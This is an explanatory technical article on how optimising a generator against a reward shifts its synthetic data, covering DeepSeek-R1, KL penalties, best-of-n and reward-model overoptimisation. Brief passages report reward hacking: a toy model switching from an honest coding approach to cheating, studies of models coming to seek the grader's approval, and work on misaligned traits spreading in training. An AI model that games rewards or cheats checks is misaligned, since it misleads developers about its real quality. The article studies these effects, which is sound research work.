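# How optimising a generator against a reward moves its synthetic data away from real-world data

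## What reward-optimised synthetic data is

Synthetic data is training data that another AI model produced, in whole or in part. Nathan Lambert uses a similarly broad definition in *Lecture 7* of a course on tuning language models. Synthetic data now makes up a large share of what new models learn from. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, counts roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens (words or pieces of words) in the pre-training data alone.

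Synthetic data often come from a model, called the generator, that developers have already tuned to score well on some reward. The reward might be a prediction of which answer people will prefer, or a check that the answer is right. Tuning makes high-scoring outputs more common and the rest rarer. This causes distribution drift, meaning that the mix of outputs differs both from what people write and from what the model would have written before tuning.

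### One training example from start to finish

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is nearly two years old, but it documents the whole chain, down to printed training examples.

The chain starts with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had learned to predict the next token on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek first fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) on a few thousand worked examples of reasoning. Then came reinforcement learning. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. On a maths question, an answer earned 1 if its final result matched the reference and 0 if it did not, with smaller matters such as format and language scored separately. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with those of the other answers to the same question:

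$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If the reward depends only on correctness and 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets an $A$ of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update then makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely.

DeepSeek sampled several answers per prompt from the model at the end of this stage and kept only the correct ones. It also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks. This left about 600,000 examples. One of them solves a competition problem in which positive numbers $a_1,\dots,a_n$ add up to 17 and $S_n$ is the smallest possible value of $\sum_k \sqrt{(2k-1)^2 + a_k^2}$. The task is to find the $n$ for which $S_n$ is a whole number.

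The generated solution starts by treating each term as the long side of a triangle, with the triangles forming a path from $(0,0)$ to $(17, n^2)$. This nearly solves the problem, because the shortest path is a straight line of length $\sqrt{n^4+289}$. But the solution then switches to a long calculus derivation of the same formula. Next come the line "Wait, that seems too simplified" and a recheck of five steps, before the answer $n = 12$. A clean write-up of the calculus version follows.

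The answer is 12, so the example stays in. A three-line solution by the straight-line route would also have passed the correctness check. The detour and the rechecking are in the data because the generator produced them and the filter didn't remove them. Tuning probably made such passages more common. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a related model trained with reinforcement learning without first learning from the worked examples, words like "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent over training.

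DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and trained six smaller models on the combined data. Training a model on another model's outputs is called distillation, and the models trained this way are called students. The reward affected these students only by influencing which texts were in their training data.

Newer pipelines vary the last step. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek tuned one specialist per domain by reinforcement learning, then combined the specialists by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the specialists' token probabilities correct it. Smaller projects still use the plain version. For *Search2Skill* (2026), two large models worked through questions from a web collection, and the researchers trained two small students on about 8,000 runs that ended in the right answer. The collection covers science, engineering,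 business and medicine, but the questions left after filtering were mainly in physics, chemistry, finance, business and economics, so the subject matter changed as well as the quality.

Synthetic data depends on how the generator was tuned as well as what it was tuned on. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) notes that specialist models trained on identical questions and answers can write different reasoning if their training methods differ, which changes what their student models learn from.

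### Where the reward comes from

The oldest source of reward for language models is human preference. People see two answers to a prompt and pick one, and a reward model learns to give a higher score to the one they picked. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from the same course, gives the usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B, $1/(1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)})$, which depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$.

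Automatic tests score an output with a check instead of an opinion, for example by matching a number or running code against test cases. In *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another large language model, a task at a computer terminal earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no credit for good intermediate steps. For written documents, the same team used preferences instead, because no fixed check could judge their quality reliably.

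An AI judge is a language model with grading instructions. Lambert estimates that it costs less than a cent per prompt, while a human comparison costs one to ten dollars or more. His rule of thumb is that AI judgements are more consistent than human ones but also more biased. The distinction between human and AI feedback is not always clear in practice. DeepSeek-R1's reward model for helpfulness supposedly represents human preferences, but it was trained on 66,000 pairs judged by DeepSeek-V3.

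Developers can also train a student model on a batch of generated data, test it, and reward the generator according to how much the student improved. This is the most direct of the four rewards if the aim is useful training data, and it doesn't require the data to look like human writing.

All of these are proxy rewards. They stand in for a quality, the true reward, that nobody can compute.

### Ways of optimising against it

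Reinforcement learning samples outputs, scores them and adjusts the model so that high scorers become more likely. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the generator as it was before this tuning:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the generator, $x$ a prompt, $y$ an answer, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty on drift. KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$, is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over outputs drawn from $p$. It is measured in nats and is zero when the distributions match.

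Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model directly on the preference pairs. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) describes it as a classification task with no explicit reward model. The model learns to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with the reference model as the baseline.

Rejection sampling generates many answers to each prompt, keeps the best and fine-tunes on them. Lambert suggests generating 10 to 30 or more per prompt. Choosing the best answers across all prompts favours easy prompts over hard ones. In his example of five prompts with four answers each, taking the top five answers overall keeps two answers to one prompt and none to another, while taking the top answer to each prompt keeps every prompt.

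Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the model. Training data built from the kept outputs is still shifted towards higher reward.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) offers at most mild evidence that filtering improves generated coding data. An AI evaluator scored 19,050 generated examples, and the filter kept the 9,139 that scored 8 or more. A model trained on those reached 23.52 on the test, against 21.61 for a random set of the same size. But training on all 19,050 gave 23.14, 21.15 and 24.75 at successive checkpoints, so swings of two points seem to happen even without filtering. The unfiltered set also finished highest, though after more training steps.

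### Three distributions

The starting point for drift can be either natural data, meaning text or images that people made or recorded from the world, or the reference model. The two can be far apart, though it's easy to treat the reference model as a substitute for natural data.

The RLHF Book, Lambert's textbook on tuning from human feedback, compares how two models respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained, names George W. Bush and then rambles on through Jeb Bush, John McCain and a string of dated fragments, much like a scraped web page. Tülu 3 405B, which has had full post-training, replies in two tidy sentences. If a developer starts a new round of reinforcement learning from a model like Tülu 3, the reference model's output is already far from web text before the first update.

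The two kinds of drift do not always rise and fall together. For example, suppose people answer a question at length 40% of the time, the reference model does so 20% of the time, and the reward favours length.

| Generator's share of long answers | KL from the reference model (nats) | KL from natural data (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (before tuning) | 0 | 0.09 |
| 40% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.83 | 0.33 |

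As the generator is optimised, its output first moves away from the reference model's and closer to human writing. It then moves past human writing and away from both. A KL penalty applies in both stages because it measures divergence from the reference model and has no term for natural data.

Both baselines, the reference model and natural data, can also shift. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, and every 400 steps DeepSeek replaced the reference model in the penalty with the latest version of the model. The penalty therefore measured only the drift since the last replacement, and a low value would not mean that the total drift was small. DeepSeek pretrained V3 only on web pages and e-books, but found that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models. By the time of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company was filtering out text from weaker models,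 which it called "implicit duplication". Drift measured against a recent, uncleaned web crawl will probably be underestimated.

### Measuring the drift

KL divergence from the reference model is easy to estimate because both models assign a probability to any text, so the log-ratio of those probabilities can be averaged over samples from the generator. The value depends on the order of the two distributions. Putting natural data first gives a high value when the generator neglects things people do write, while putting the generator first gives a high value when it produces text people would hardly ever write.

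KL divergence from natural data can't be computed directly, because human text comes with no probabilities attached. Perplexity is a partial substitute. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives each token, so a perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The log of a model's perplexity on human text equals the entropy of that text (its inherent unpredictability) plus the KL divergence from human text to the model, per token. Nobody knows the entropy, but it is the same for every model, so the difference in log-perplexity between two models on the same text equals the difference in their KL divergence. Researchers also use perplexity to score generated text under another model. In that case a low value shows that the text is predictable but not that it is human-like, since even a sentence repeated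 forty times has very low perplexity.

Researchers commonly measure variety by turning each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for similar texts, and measuring how spread out the embeddings are. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether 21 such measures respond to the number of groups in the data, how evenly texts fall across the groups, and how far apart the groups are. The most popular measure, the mean distance between pairs, did worse than several alternatives on all three, so findings that rest on it alone deserve some caution. Graph entropy did best overall.

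The Vendi score measures the effective number of distinct items in a collection, based on the similarity between every pair of items. It is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the eigenvalues of the normalised similarity matrix. For n items, it ranges from 1, when all are identical, to n, when no two have anything in common. *The Vendi Score* (2022) uses the example of 90 blue diamonds and 10 yellow squares. If the two shapes count as completely dissimilar, that collection scores about 1.4, and an even split would score 2.

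AUROC measures how well a classifier can tell two sources apart. It is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen generated text a higher "generated" score than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A high value doesn't show which differences the classifier used, and a single formatting habit could be enough to produce it.

### Selection, sampling error and intended change

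Synthetic data can drift from real-world data even without a reward. If one kind of answer appears on average once in 10,000 outputs, a sample of 10,000 has about a 37% chance of missing it, and a student model trained on that sample has no example to learn from. In ordinary model collapse, models train on model output over several rounds and these losses add up, with rare cases disappearing first. Lambert calls this an outdated worry that mostly applies to single models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered text, and says it can be avoided by mixing in human data, using diverse teachers, removing duplicates, and filtering strictly for quality.

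A larger sample mostly removes sampling error, but it doesn't prevent the losses caused by selection. Among a million outputs, the rare answer will appear about a hundred times, but if it scores badly, a filter removes all hundred. Selection can also turn a rare output into the usual one, which sampling error does only by luck. A strict quality filter, the last item on Lambert's list, therefore protects against drift from sampling error but causes drift from selection.

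Some of that drift is intended. On AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's share of correct answers rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, which is a large change of distribution by any of the measures above that compare probabilities. DeepSeek also wanted to move away from human reasoning, on the grounds that imitating people limits a model to their level.

The same training also led DeepSeek-R1-Zero to sometimes switch between English and Chinese partway through its reasoning, which the correctness check did not penalise. For DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward based on the share of words in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language stable but made the model's code slightly worse.

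## How optimisation reweights the generator's outputs

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For a single prompt, the exact solution multiplies each output's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the output's reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Training only approximates this solution, and some recipes optimise a different objective. Still, the formula shows why tuning changes the mix of outputs, including parts that nobody meant to change.

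### The exact optimum

Fix a prompt, and write $p(y)$ for the reference model's probability of output $y$ and $r(y)$ for its reward. Define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the total that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logs and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{p(y)} + \beta \ln Z$. If we put that in place of the reward in the objective, the $p$ terms cancel and leave

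$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every generator. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the only optimum, and any other generator falls short of the maximum by β times its divergence from $\pi^*$.

If three possible outputs have rewards 0, 1 and 2, their multipliers at β = 1 are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. At β = 0.5 they are 1, 7.39 and 54.6.

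| β | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Mean reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before tuning | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | under 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.97 | 1.47 |

As β falls, each additional unit of reward adds more divergence. The first 0.65 of extra reward adds 0.32 nats, while the last 0.21 in the table adds 0.55. As β approaches zero, the probability of C approaches 1 and the divergence approaches ln(1/0.2), or 1.61 nats.

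B has a higher reward than the reference model's average output, so its share first rises, reaching about 0.32 near β = 2.2. Its share then falls as the average reward rises above B's. An answer that scores higher than most of the reference model's outputs can therefore still almost disappear from the synthetic data.

Only differences in reward matter, because adding a constant to every reward multiplies every output's weight by the same factor, which the rescaling removes. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. You can therefore infer little about drift from knowing that a developer used β = 0.05 unless you also know how widely the rewards were spread.

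When the reward is an automatic check that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, all the right answers get the same multiplier, so they keep their proportions relative to each other. As β shrinks, the wrong answers vanish, leaving the reference model's own distribution of right answers. If the reference model is right a quarter of the time, the divergence can't exceed ln 4, or 1.39 nats, and no feature of the outputs can become more than four times as common, however hard the developer optimises. Apart from the effect of its other filters, DeepSeek reached the same limit by keeping only correct samples for its smaller models.

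### Why unrewarded features spread

Write $\lambda$ for $1/\beta$, so that a larger $\lambda$ means stronger optimisation. Differentiating the log of the formula gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\ln \pi_\lambda(y) = r(y) - \bar r_\lambda$$

where $\bar r_\lambda$ is the mean reward at that strength. Each output grows or shrinks in proportion to how far its reward lies above or below the current average. Now let $f(y)$ be any feature of an output, such as its length, or a 1 or 0 for whether it contains a bulleted list. Multiplying by $f(y)\,\pi_\lambda(y)$ and summing over all outputs gives

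$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[f] = \mathbb{E}_\lambda[f r] - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[f]\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(f, r)$$

As optimisation gets stronger, the average of any feature changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward. This holds whatever the developer intended, and whether or not the feature caused the reward.

Suppose half of a model's answers to a maths question are right. Of the right answers, 60% end with a short recap, compared with 20% of the wrong ones, perhaps because the model adds recaps when the working has gone smoothly. The reward depends only on the final number, so adding a recap to a wrong answer earns nothing. Optimisation still makes recaps more common because they are correlated with the reward. They start out in 40% of answers, and their covariance with the reward is 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. They appear in 49% of answers at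 β = 1, 55% at β = 0.5, and 60% in the limit as β approaches 0.

For a yes-or-no feature, the covariance equals $q(1-q)$ times the difference in mean reward between outputs with the feature and outputs without it, where $q$ is the feature's current share. Answers with a recap are right 75% of the time and answers without one 33% of the time, so the covariance is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.42 ≈ 0.1, as before. A very rare feature therefore spreads slowly at first, even if the reward strongly favours it. The covariance can also change sign during optimisation, as it did for B in the table.

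Setting $f = r$ shows that the expected reward grows at a rate equal to the reward's variance. The KL divergence grows at $\lambda$ times that variance. When optimisation is weak, reward therefore rises in proportion to $\lambda$ while KL rises only with $\lambda^2$, so the first gains in reward add little divergence.

Pursuing a feature that merely accompanies the reward can look like success until conditions change. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a well-known case in which a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin.

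Evolutionary biologists have used the same bookkeeping for decades. *Is information a selectable trait?*, a paper from 2014, sets out the equation that George Price published in 1970 for the change in a trait's average between one generation and the next. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) gives it in this form:

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{1}{\bar w}\,\mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \frac{1}{\bar w}\,\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]$$

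Here $z$ is the trait and $w$ is fitness, which *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) defines as the number of descendants per ancestor. The first term is selection, and the second is transmission, meaning changes between ancestor and descendant, such as mutations. In the ideal optimum, $e^{r/\beta}$ acts as fitness, and the transmission term is zero because only the outputs' frequencies change, not the outputs themselves. With the recap numbers and β = 1, the selection term is 0.092, which raises the trait's frequency from 40% to 49%. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* treats Price's equation as accounting rather than a law of motion. That seems right for generators too, since nobody can forecast which features will spread without first measuring which ones correlate with reward.

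Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published on 3 December with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, studies the same question in real training runs, namely why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning and which training pressures are responsible. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework that describes those pressures quantitatively, and verifies it empirically across reinforcement learning pipelines. The aim is to find out which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can remove the cause instead of treating the symptom. The covariance identity can partly do this for an ideal optimum on a single prompt, but training a real network involves further pressures.

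### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling reweights outputs too, but by rank. Let $u$ be the fraction of the reference model's outputs that score below a given output. If there are no ties, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for ordinary outputs. For the best of n draws its density is $n u^{n-1}$, because the other n − 1 draws must all score lower. The divergence is then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

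Ties lower it, because with a right-or-wrong check, a group of samples often contains several equally good answers, and picking one of them at random adds no further selection. The last column below assumes such a check and a model that is right a quarter of the time.

| n | KL with no ties (nats) | Average rank of the kept output | KL with a right-or-wrong check (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80th percentile | 0.41 |
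| 16 | 1.84 | 94th percentile | 1.32 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98th percentile | 1.39 |

The divergence grows slowly with n. Quadrupling n from 16 to 64 adds only 1.34 nats without ties, and almost nothing with the check, because the divergence has already reached its ceiling of ln 4. Lambert suggests 10 to 30 samples per prompt. If the developer keeps only the best one, the divergence is at most 1.4 nats for 10 samples and 2.4 nats for 30.

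Since $n u^{n-1}$ never exceeds n, best-of-n can't make any output more than n times as common. A phrase that appears in one answer in a thousand can reach at most 6.4% of the data with n = 64. The exponential formula has no such fixed cap. With a small enough β, it could put the same phrase in virtually every answer, with a KL divergence from the original generator of about ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

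Ranking also protects against extreme scores. On the three outputs A, B and C, best-of-4 gives probabilities of about 0.06, 0.35 and 0.59. If C's reward were 200 instead of 2, these probabilities would stay the same, while the exponential formula at β = 1 would put nearly all the probability on C. Ranking therefore helps when the reward model gives an output a very high score by mistake, but not when it ranks a bad output first by a small margin.

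### Where real training leaves the formula

The formula describes where the generator ends up if training runs to completion, but developers usually stop early. The path that training takes therefore matters, and gradient training doesn't follow the path given by lowering β in the formula.

Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* shows this with a policy over three actions. The policy has one adjustable number (a logit) per action, and each update changes it in proportion to the action's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average. Suppose two outputs each earn 1, with probabilities 0.10 and 0.05, and everything else earns 0. Both have an advantage of 0.85, but their updates are proportional to 0.085 for the first and 0.043 for the second, so the ratio of their probabilities grows beyond 2 to 1. Under the exact formula, the ratio would stay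 at 2 to 1 for every value of β.

Geodesic proves that in the smooth version of this model, the ratio keeps growing throughout training, provided that some third action earns less. Real training estimates each update from a limited number of samples, which adds randomness. In simulations that began with two equally good actions at equal probability, different runs ended with different mixes, because whichever action was sampled more often in the first few steps gained a self-reinforcing advantage. Larger batches and smaller updates reduced the differences between runs.

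In another of the toy examples, an honest approach to a coding task succeeds 80% of the time and a cheat always succeeds. If cheating starts out rare enough, the model learns the honest approach first and looks well trained, but with more training steps it switches to cheating. A developer who collected synthetic data halfway through would get quite a different dataset from one who waited, even with the same reward and starting model.

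Geodesic says that toy models don't prove anything about language models. There is little evidence from real language models about features the reward ignores, and least about hidden features such as motives. Højmark and colleagues looked for models that had come to care about pleasing the grader. They used synthetic documents to teach a model what its grader favours and what another authority favours, such as its users or the law. They repeated this from several points in a reinforcement learning run to see how training changed which one the model followed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried this on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains on automatically checked answers. The effect that Højmark and colleagues reported did not appear. One failed replication on a different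 model doesn't settle much, but it counts against assuming that the same reward always produces the same side effects.

Training can even make a correct answer less likely. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives equations for RLVR that resemble the replicator equation of evolutionary theory, in which a type grows when its fitness exceeds the average. Correct strategies that are hard and specific to one field can fall below the threshold and become less likely, while easier general-purpose methods such as brute computation spread. The paper calls this "expression pruning". In the ideal formula with a right-or-wrong reward, no correct answer to a prompt becomes less likely, so any such pruning comes from the training process.

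Many training programs implement the KL penalty in a way that changes the objective. Computing the KL divergence over all possible texts is infeasible, so programs estimate it from samples. The simplest estimate, K1, is the log of the ratio of the generator's probability for each token to the reference model's. A steadier alternative, K3, is $\rho - 1 - \ln\rho$, where $\rho$ is the reference model's probability divided by the generator's. Both give the right divergence on average, but Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comedy of Estimators* that this doesn't guarantee the right gradient, which is what training uses. The gradient depends on whether the program subtracts the estimate from the reward or adds it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises directly.

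Experiments on mathematics problems, using two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, compared K1 and K3, each placed in either the reward or the loss. Only K1 in the reward gives an unbiased gradient. K1 in the loss has an expected gradient of zero, so it should act like no penalty, but it made training unstable at several values of β. K3 in the reward led to collapse. K3 in the loss, which GRPO made popular, trained stably but didn't optimise the intended objective. K1 in the reward produced better models, both on mathematics and on college science questions outside the training data.

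GRPO puts K3 in the loss, where its gradient, averaged over the generator's own samples, equals the gradient of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ at each token. This is the standard divergence with its two distributions swapped, and it penalises the generator for moving away from outputs the reference model produces. For outputs a single token long, the optimum multiplies each reference probability by $\beta/(\mu - r)$, where $\mu$ is a constant that makes the new probabilities sum to 1. For A, B and C at β = 0.5, that gives 0.12, 0.13 and 0.75, where the standard formula gave 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80, so A, the worst output, keeps three times the share. A one-line difference in the code can therefore produce quite different data at the same β.

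GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which affects the strength of the reweighting. The gap between a right answer's advantage and a wrong one's is 2.3 when 4 of 16 answers are right, but 4.1 when only 1 is. Since larger rewards are equivalent to a smaller β, GRPO reweights answers to questions with rare successes more strongly than the nominal β would produce.

Some recipes for automatically checked rewards drop the penalty, on the grounds that it is less necessary when a correctness check, which is harder to fool, replaces the reward model. But when β is exactly zero, the objective no longer has a single optimum. Any distribution over right answers scores equally well, including one that always gives the same answer in the same words. As β approaches zero, the formula's optimum keeps the reference model's proportions among the right answers. Without a penalty, the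 objective doesn't preserve those proportions, and the final mix depends on the starting probabilities, chance and the details of the updates.

The formula treats each prompt separately, so it predicts no change on prompts that training never touches. A real generator uses the same parameters for every prompt, so its outputs change on those prompts too, and in Price's terms the transmission term is no longer zero. When OpenAI trained models by reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that targeted beneficial traits, the improvements extended beyond the training domains, as intended. But there is no obvious reason why only welcome traits should spread. A habit rewarded on maths questions can also appear in synthetic emails, where nobody rewarded it.

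Because its outputs share parameters, a generator may also be unable to reach the ideal distribution. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses the fact that a KL-penalised objective is strongly concave in the generator's probabilities, so it has only one peak. The paper trains two models against each other, one writing faulty reasoning steps and the other trying to catch them, and proves that an equilibrium exists. A footnote adds that this doesn't guarantee that any single setting of the network's weights achieves the equilibrium, and that gradient training might not find it. The same caution applies to a single generator.

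The five- to sevenfold rise of words like "wait" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero hints at how much these departures matter. If its training questions were about as hard as AIME 2024, where it started with 15.6% of answers right, selecting for correctness alone could have multiplied the frequency of such words by at most 6.4. Reaching that limit would require every one of them to have originally occurred in a right answer. The observed rise is close to or above the limit, so pure reweighting probably doesn't account for all of it.

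### Outputs the reference model never produces

Because multiplying zero by $e^{r/\beta}$ gives zero, the ideal optimum can't contain anything that the reference model has no chance of writing, whatever the reward. Best-of-n has the same limit, since it only returns outputs that the model has written.

Taken literally, this rules out very little, because a language model normally gives every token, and therefore every text, some probability above zero. The practical limit comes from sampling. A run of 10,000 steps with 512 outputs per step, roughly the scale of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, draws about five million outputs. A solution with a probability of one in ten billion will almost certainly not be among them, and training can't reinforce a solution that was never sampled.

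But these odds change during training. Suppose a solution needs ten particular moves in a row, and the reference model makes each with probability 0.1, which gives the full sequence a probability of one in ten billion. If practice on easier questions raises the probability of each move to 0.6, the full sequence has a probability of about 0.6%, or one in 165. It will then soon turn up in the samples, and reinforcement can make it common. This transfer is possible because prompts share parameters, which also makes the formula's predictions for other prompts inaccurate. A generator can therefore come to write text that would not have turned up in any practical number of samples from the reference model.

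Real training does seem able to produce behaviour that was out of the base model's reach, and the most direct evidence comes from Koller's *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026). Reasoning models have begun to use odd, non-standard and sometimes apparently nonsensical language in their working. Koller found that this drift arises specifically when RLVR trains a model on new kinds of reasoning task, where the target behaviour can't be drawn out of the base model. This is awkward for synthetic data, because the tasks where a tuned generator's data would be most useful for teaching also tend to be the ones where its text is least like anything people write.

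Koller also proves that RLVR permits unlimited language drift, while supervised fine-tuning does not. This fits the objective with no penalty, which rewards a right answer reached in gibberish as much as one reached in plain English. Supervised fine-tuning has a fixed text to imitate. So does a student that trains on a fixed batch of a generator's outputs, but if the batch contains strange language, the student is trained to imitate that too.

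A second proof in the same paper shows that constraining language drift also constrains expected reward. The KL-penalised optimum has a simpler form of this property, since tightening the limit on divergence lowers the maximum reward unless the tighter limit still allows the highest possible reward. The size of this sacrifice in practice is a separate question, but it was small when DeepSeek tested a reward for staying in one language.

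## How errors in the reward grow under optimisation

A proxy reward equals an output's true quality plus an error. An output can score highly because it is good or because its error is positive, and tuning makes both kinds of output more common. Average error therefore grows along with average quality, and past some point quality can fall while the score keeps rising, which is called overoptimisation. This is hard to detect in synthetic data when a developer filters the data with the same reward model, because the developer sees only the score.

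### True quality plus noise

Suppose the true quality of a model's answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution, so the errors average zero over all answers. Best-of-n sampling then gives the following averages.

| n | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true quality | Winner's error |
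|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Half of the winner's score is error, for any $n$. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove more generally that when quality $v$ and error $\epsilon$ are independent and normally distributed, quality makes up a share $\mathrm{Var}(v)/(\mathrm{Var}(v)+\mathrm{Var}(\epsilon))$ of any gain in the score. If the standard deviation of the error were doubled, that share would be a fifth, and the best of 64 answers would have a quality of 1.05 and an error of 4.19.

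Even so, more optimisation still helps in this example, just less than the score suggests. The covariance identity for the ideal KL-penalised optimum shows what it takes for quality to fall. With the reward $r = v + \epsilon$ and optimisation strength $\lambda$,

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[v] = \mathrm{Var}_\lambda(v) + \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(v, \epsilon)$$

If the reward's errors are independent of true quality, the covariance is zero and true quality keeps rising. True quality falls only when the covariance is below $-\mathrm{Var}(v)$. This happens when the outputs the reward overrates most are also worse than the rest, by enough to outweigh the effect of selecting for true quality.

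Such errors tend to appear where the reward model had few training examples. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with answer length, and the numbers here are made up to show the effect. Let $x$ be length in hundreds of words, and let true quality be $x - x^2/8$, which peaks at 400 words. A reward model trained only on answers of up to 200 words might learn the straight line $0.75x$. Within that range, its error is at most 0.125. It overrates a 400-word answer by 1 and an 800-word answer by 6. Lengthening an answer from 400 to 600 words raises its score from 3 to 4.5 but lowers its true quality from 2 to 1.5. Since the learned reward rises with length, tuning moves the generator towards the lengths where the reward is least accurate.

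Both effects are forms of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues call the effect "regressional" when the reward's error is plain noise and "extremal" when outputs leave the range of the training examples.

### The gold-model experiments

Collecting enough human judgements to trace the whole curve would cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a GPT-3-family language model against each proxy and used the gold score as the true reward.

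Gold reward first rose and then fell, while proxy reward went on rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and set the starting model's gold reward to 0. The curves then fit

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy reward model.

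For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with height $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) Gold reward returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta - \beta \ln d$, so gold reward peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ with height $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. It returns to its starting level at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL.

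For example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion samples per prompt, far more than anyone will draw. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gain from reinforcement learning would peak at 7.4 nats and disappear at 55, which a long training run could reach.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n law from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning law has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so they think it probably fails near the start of training.

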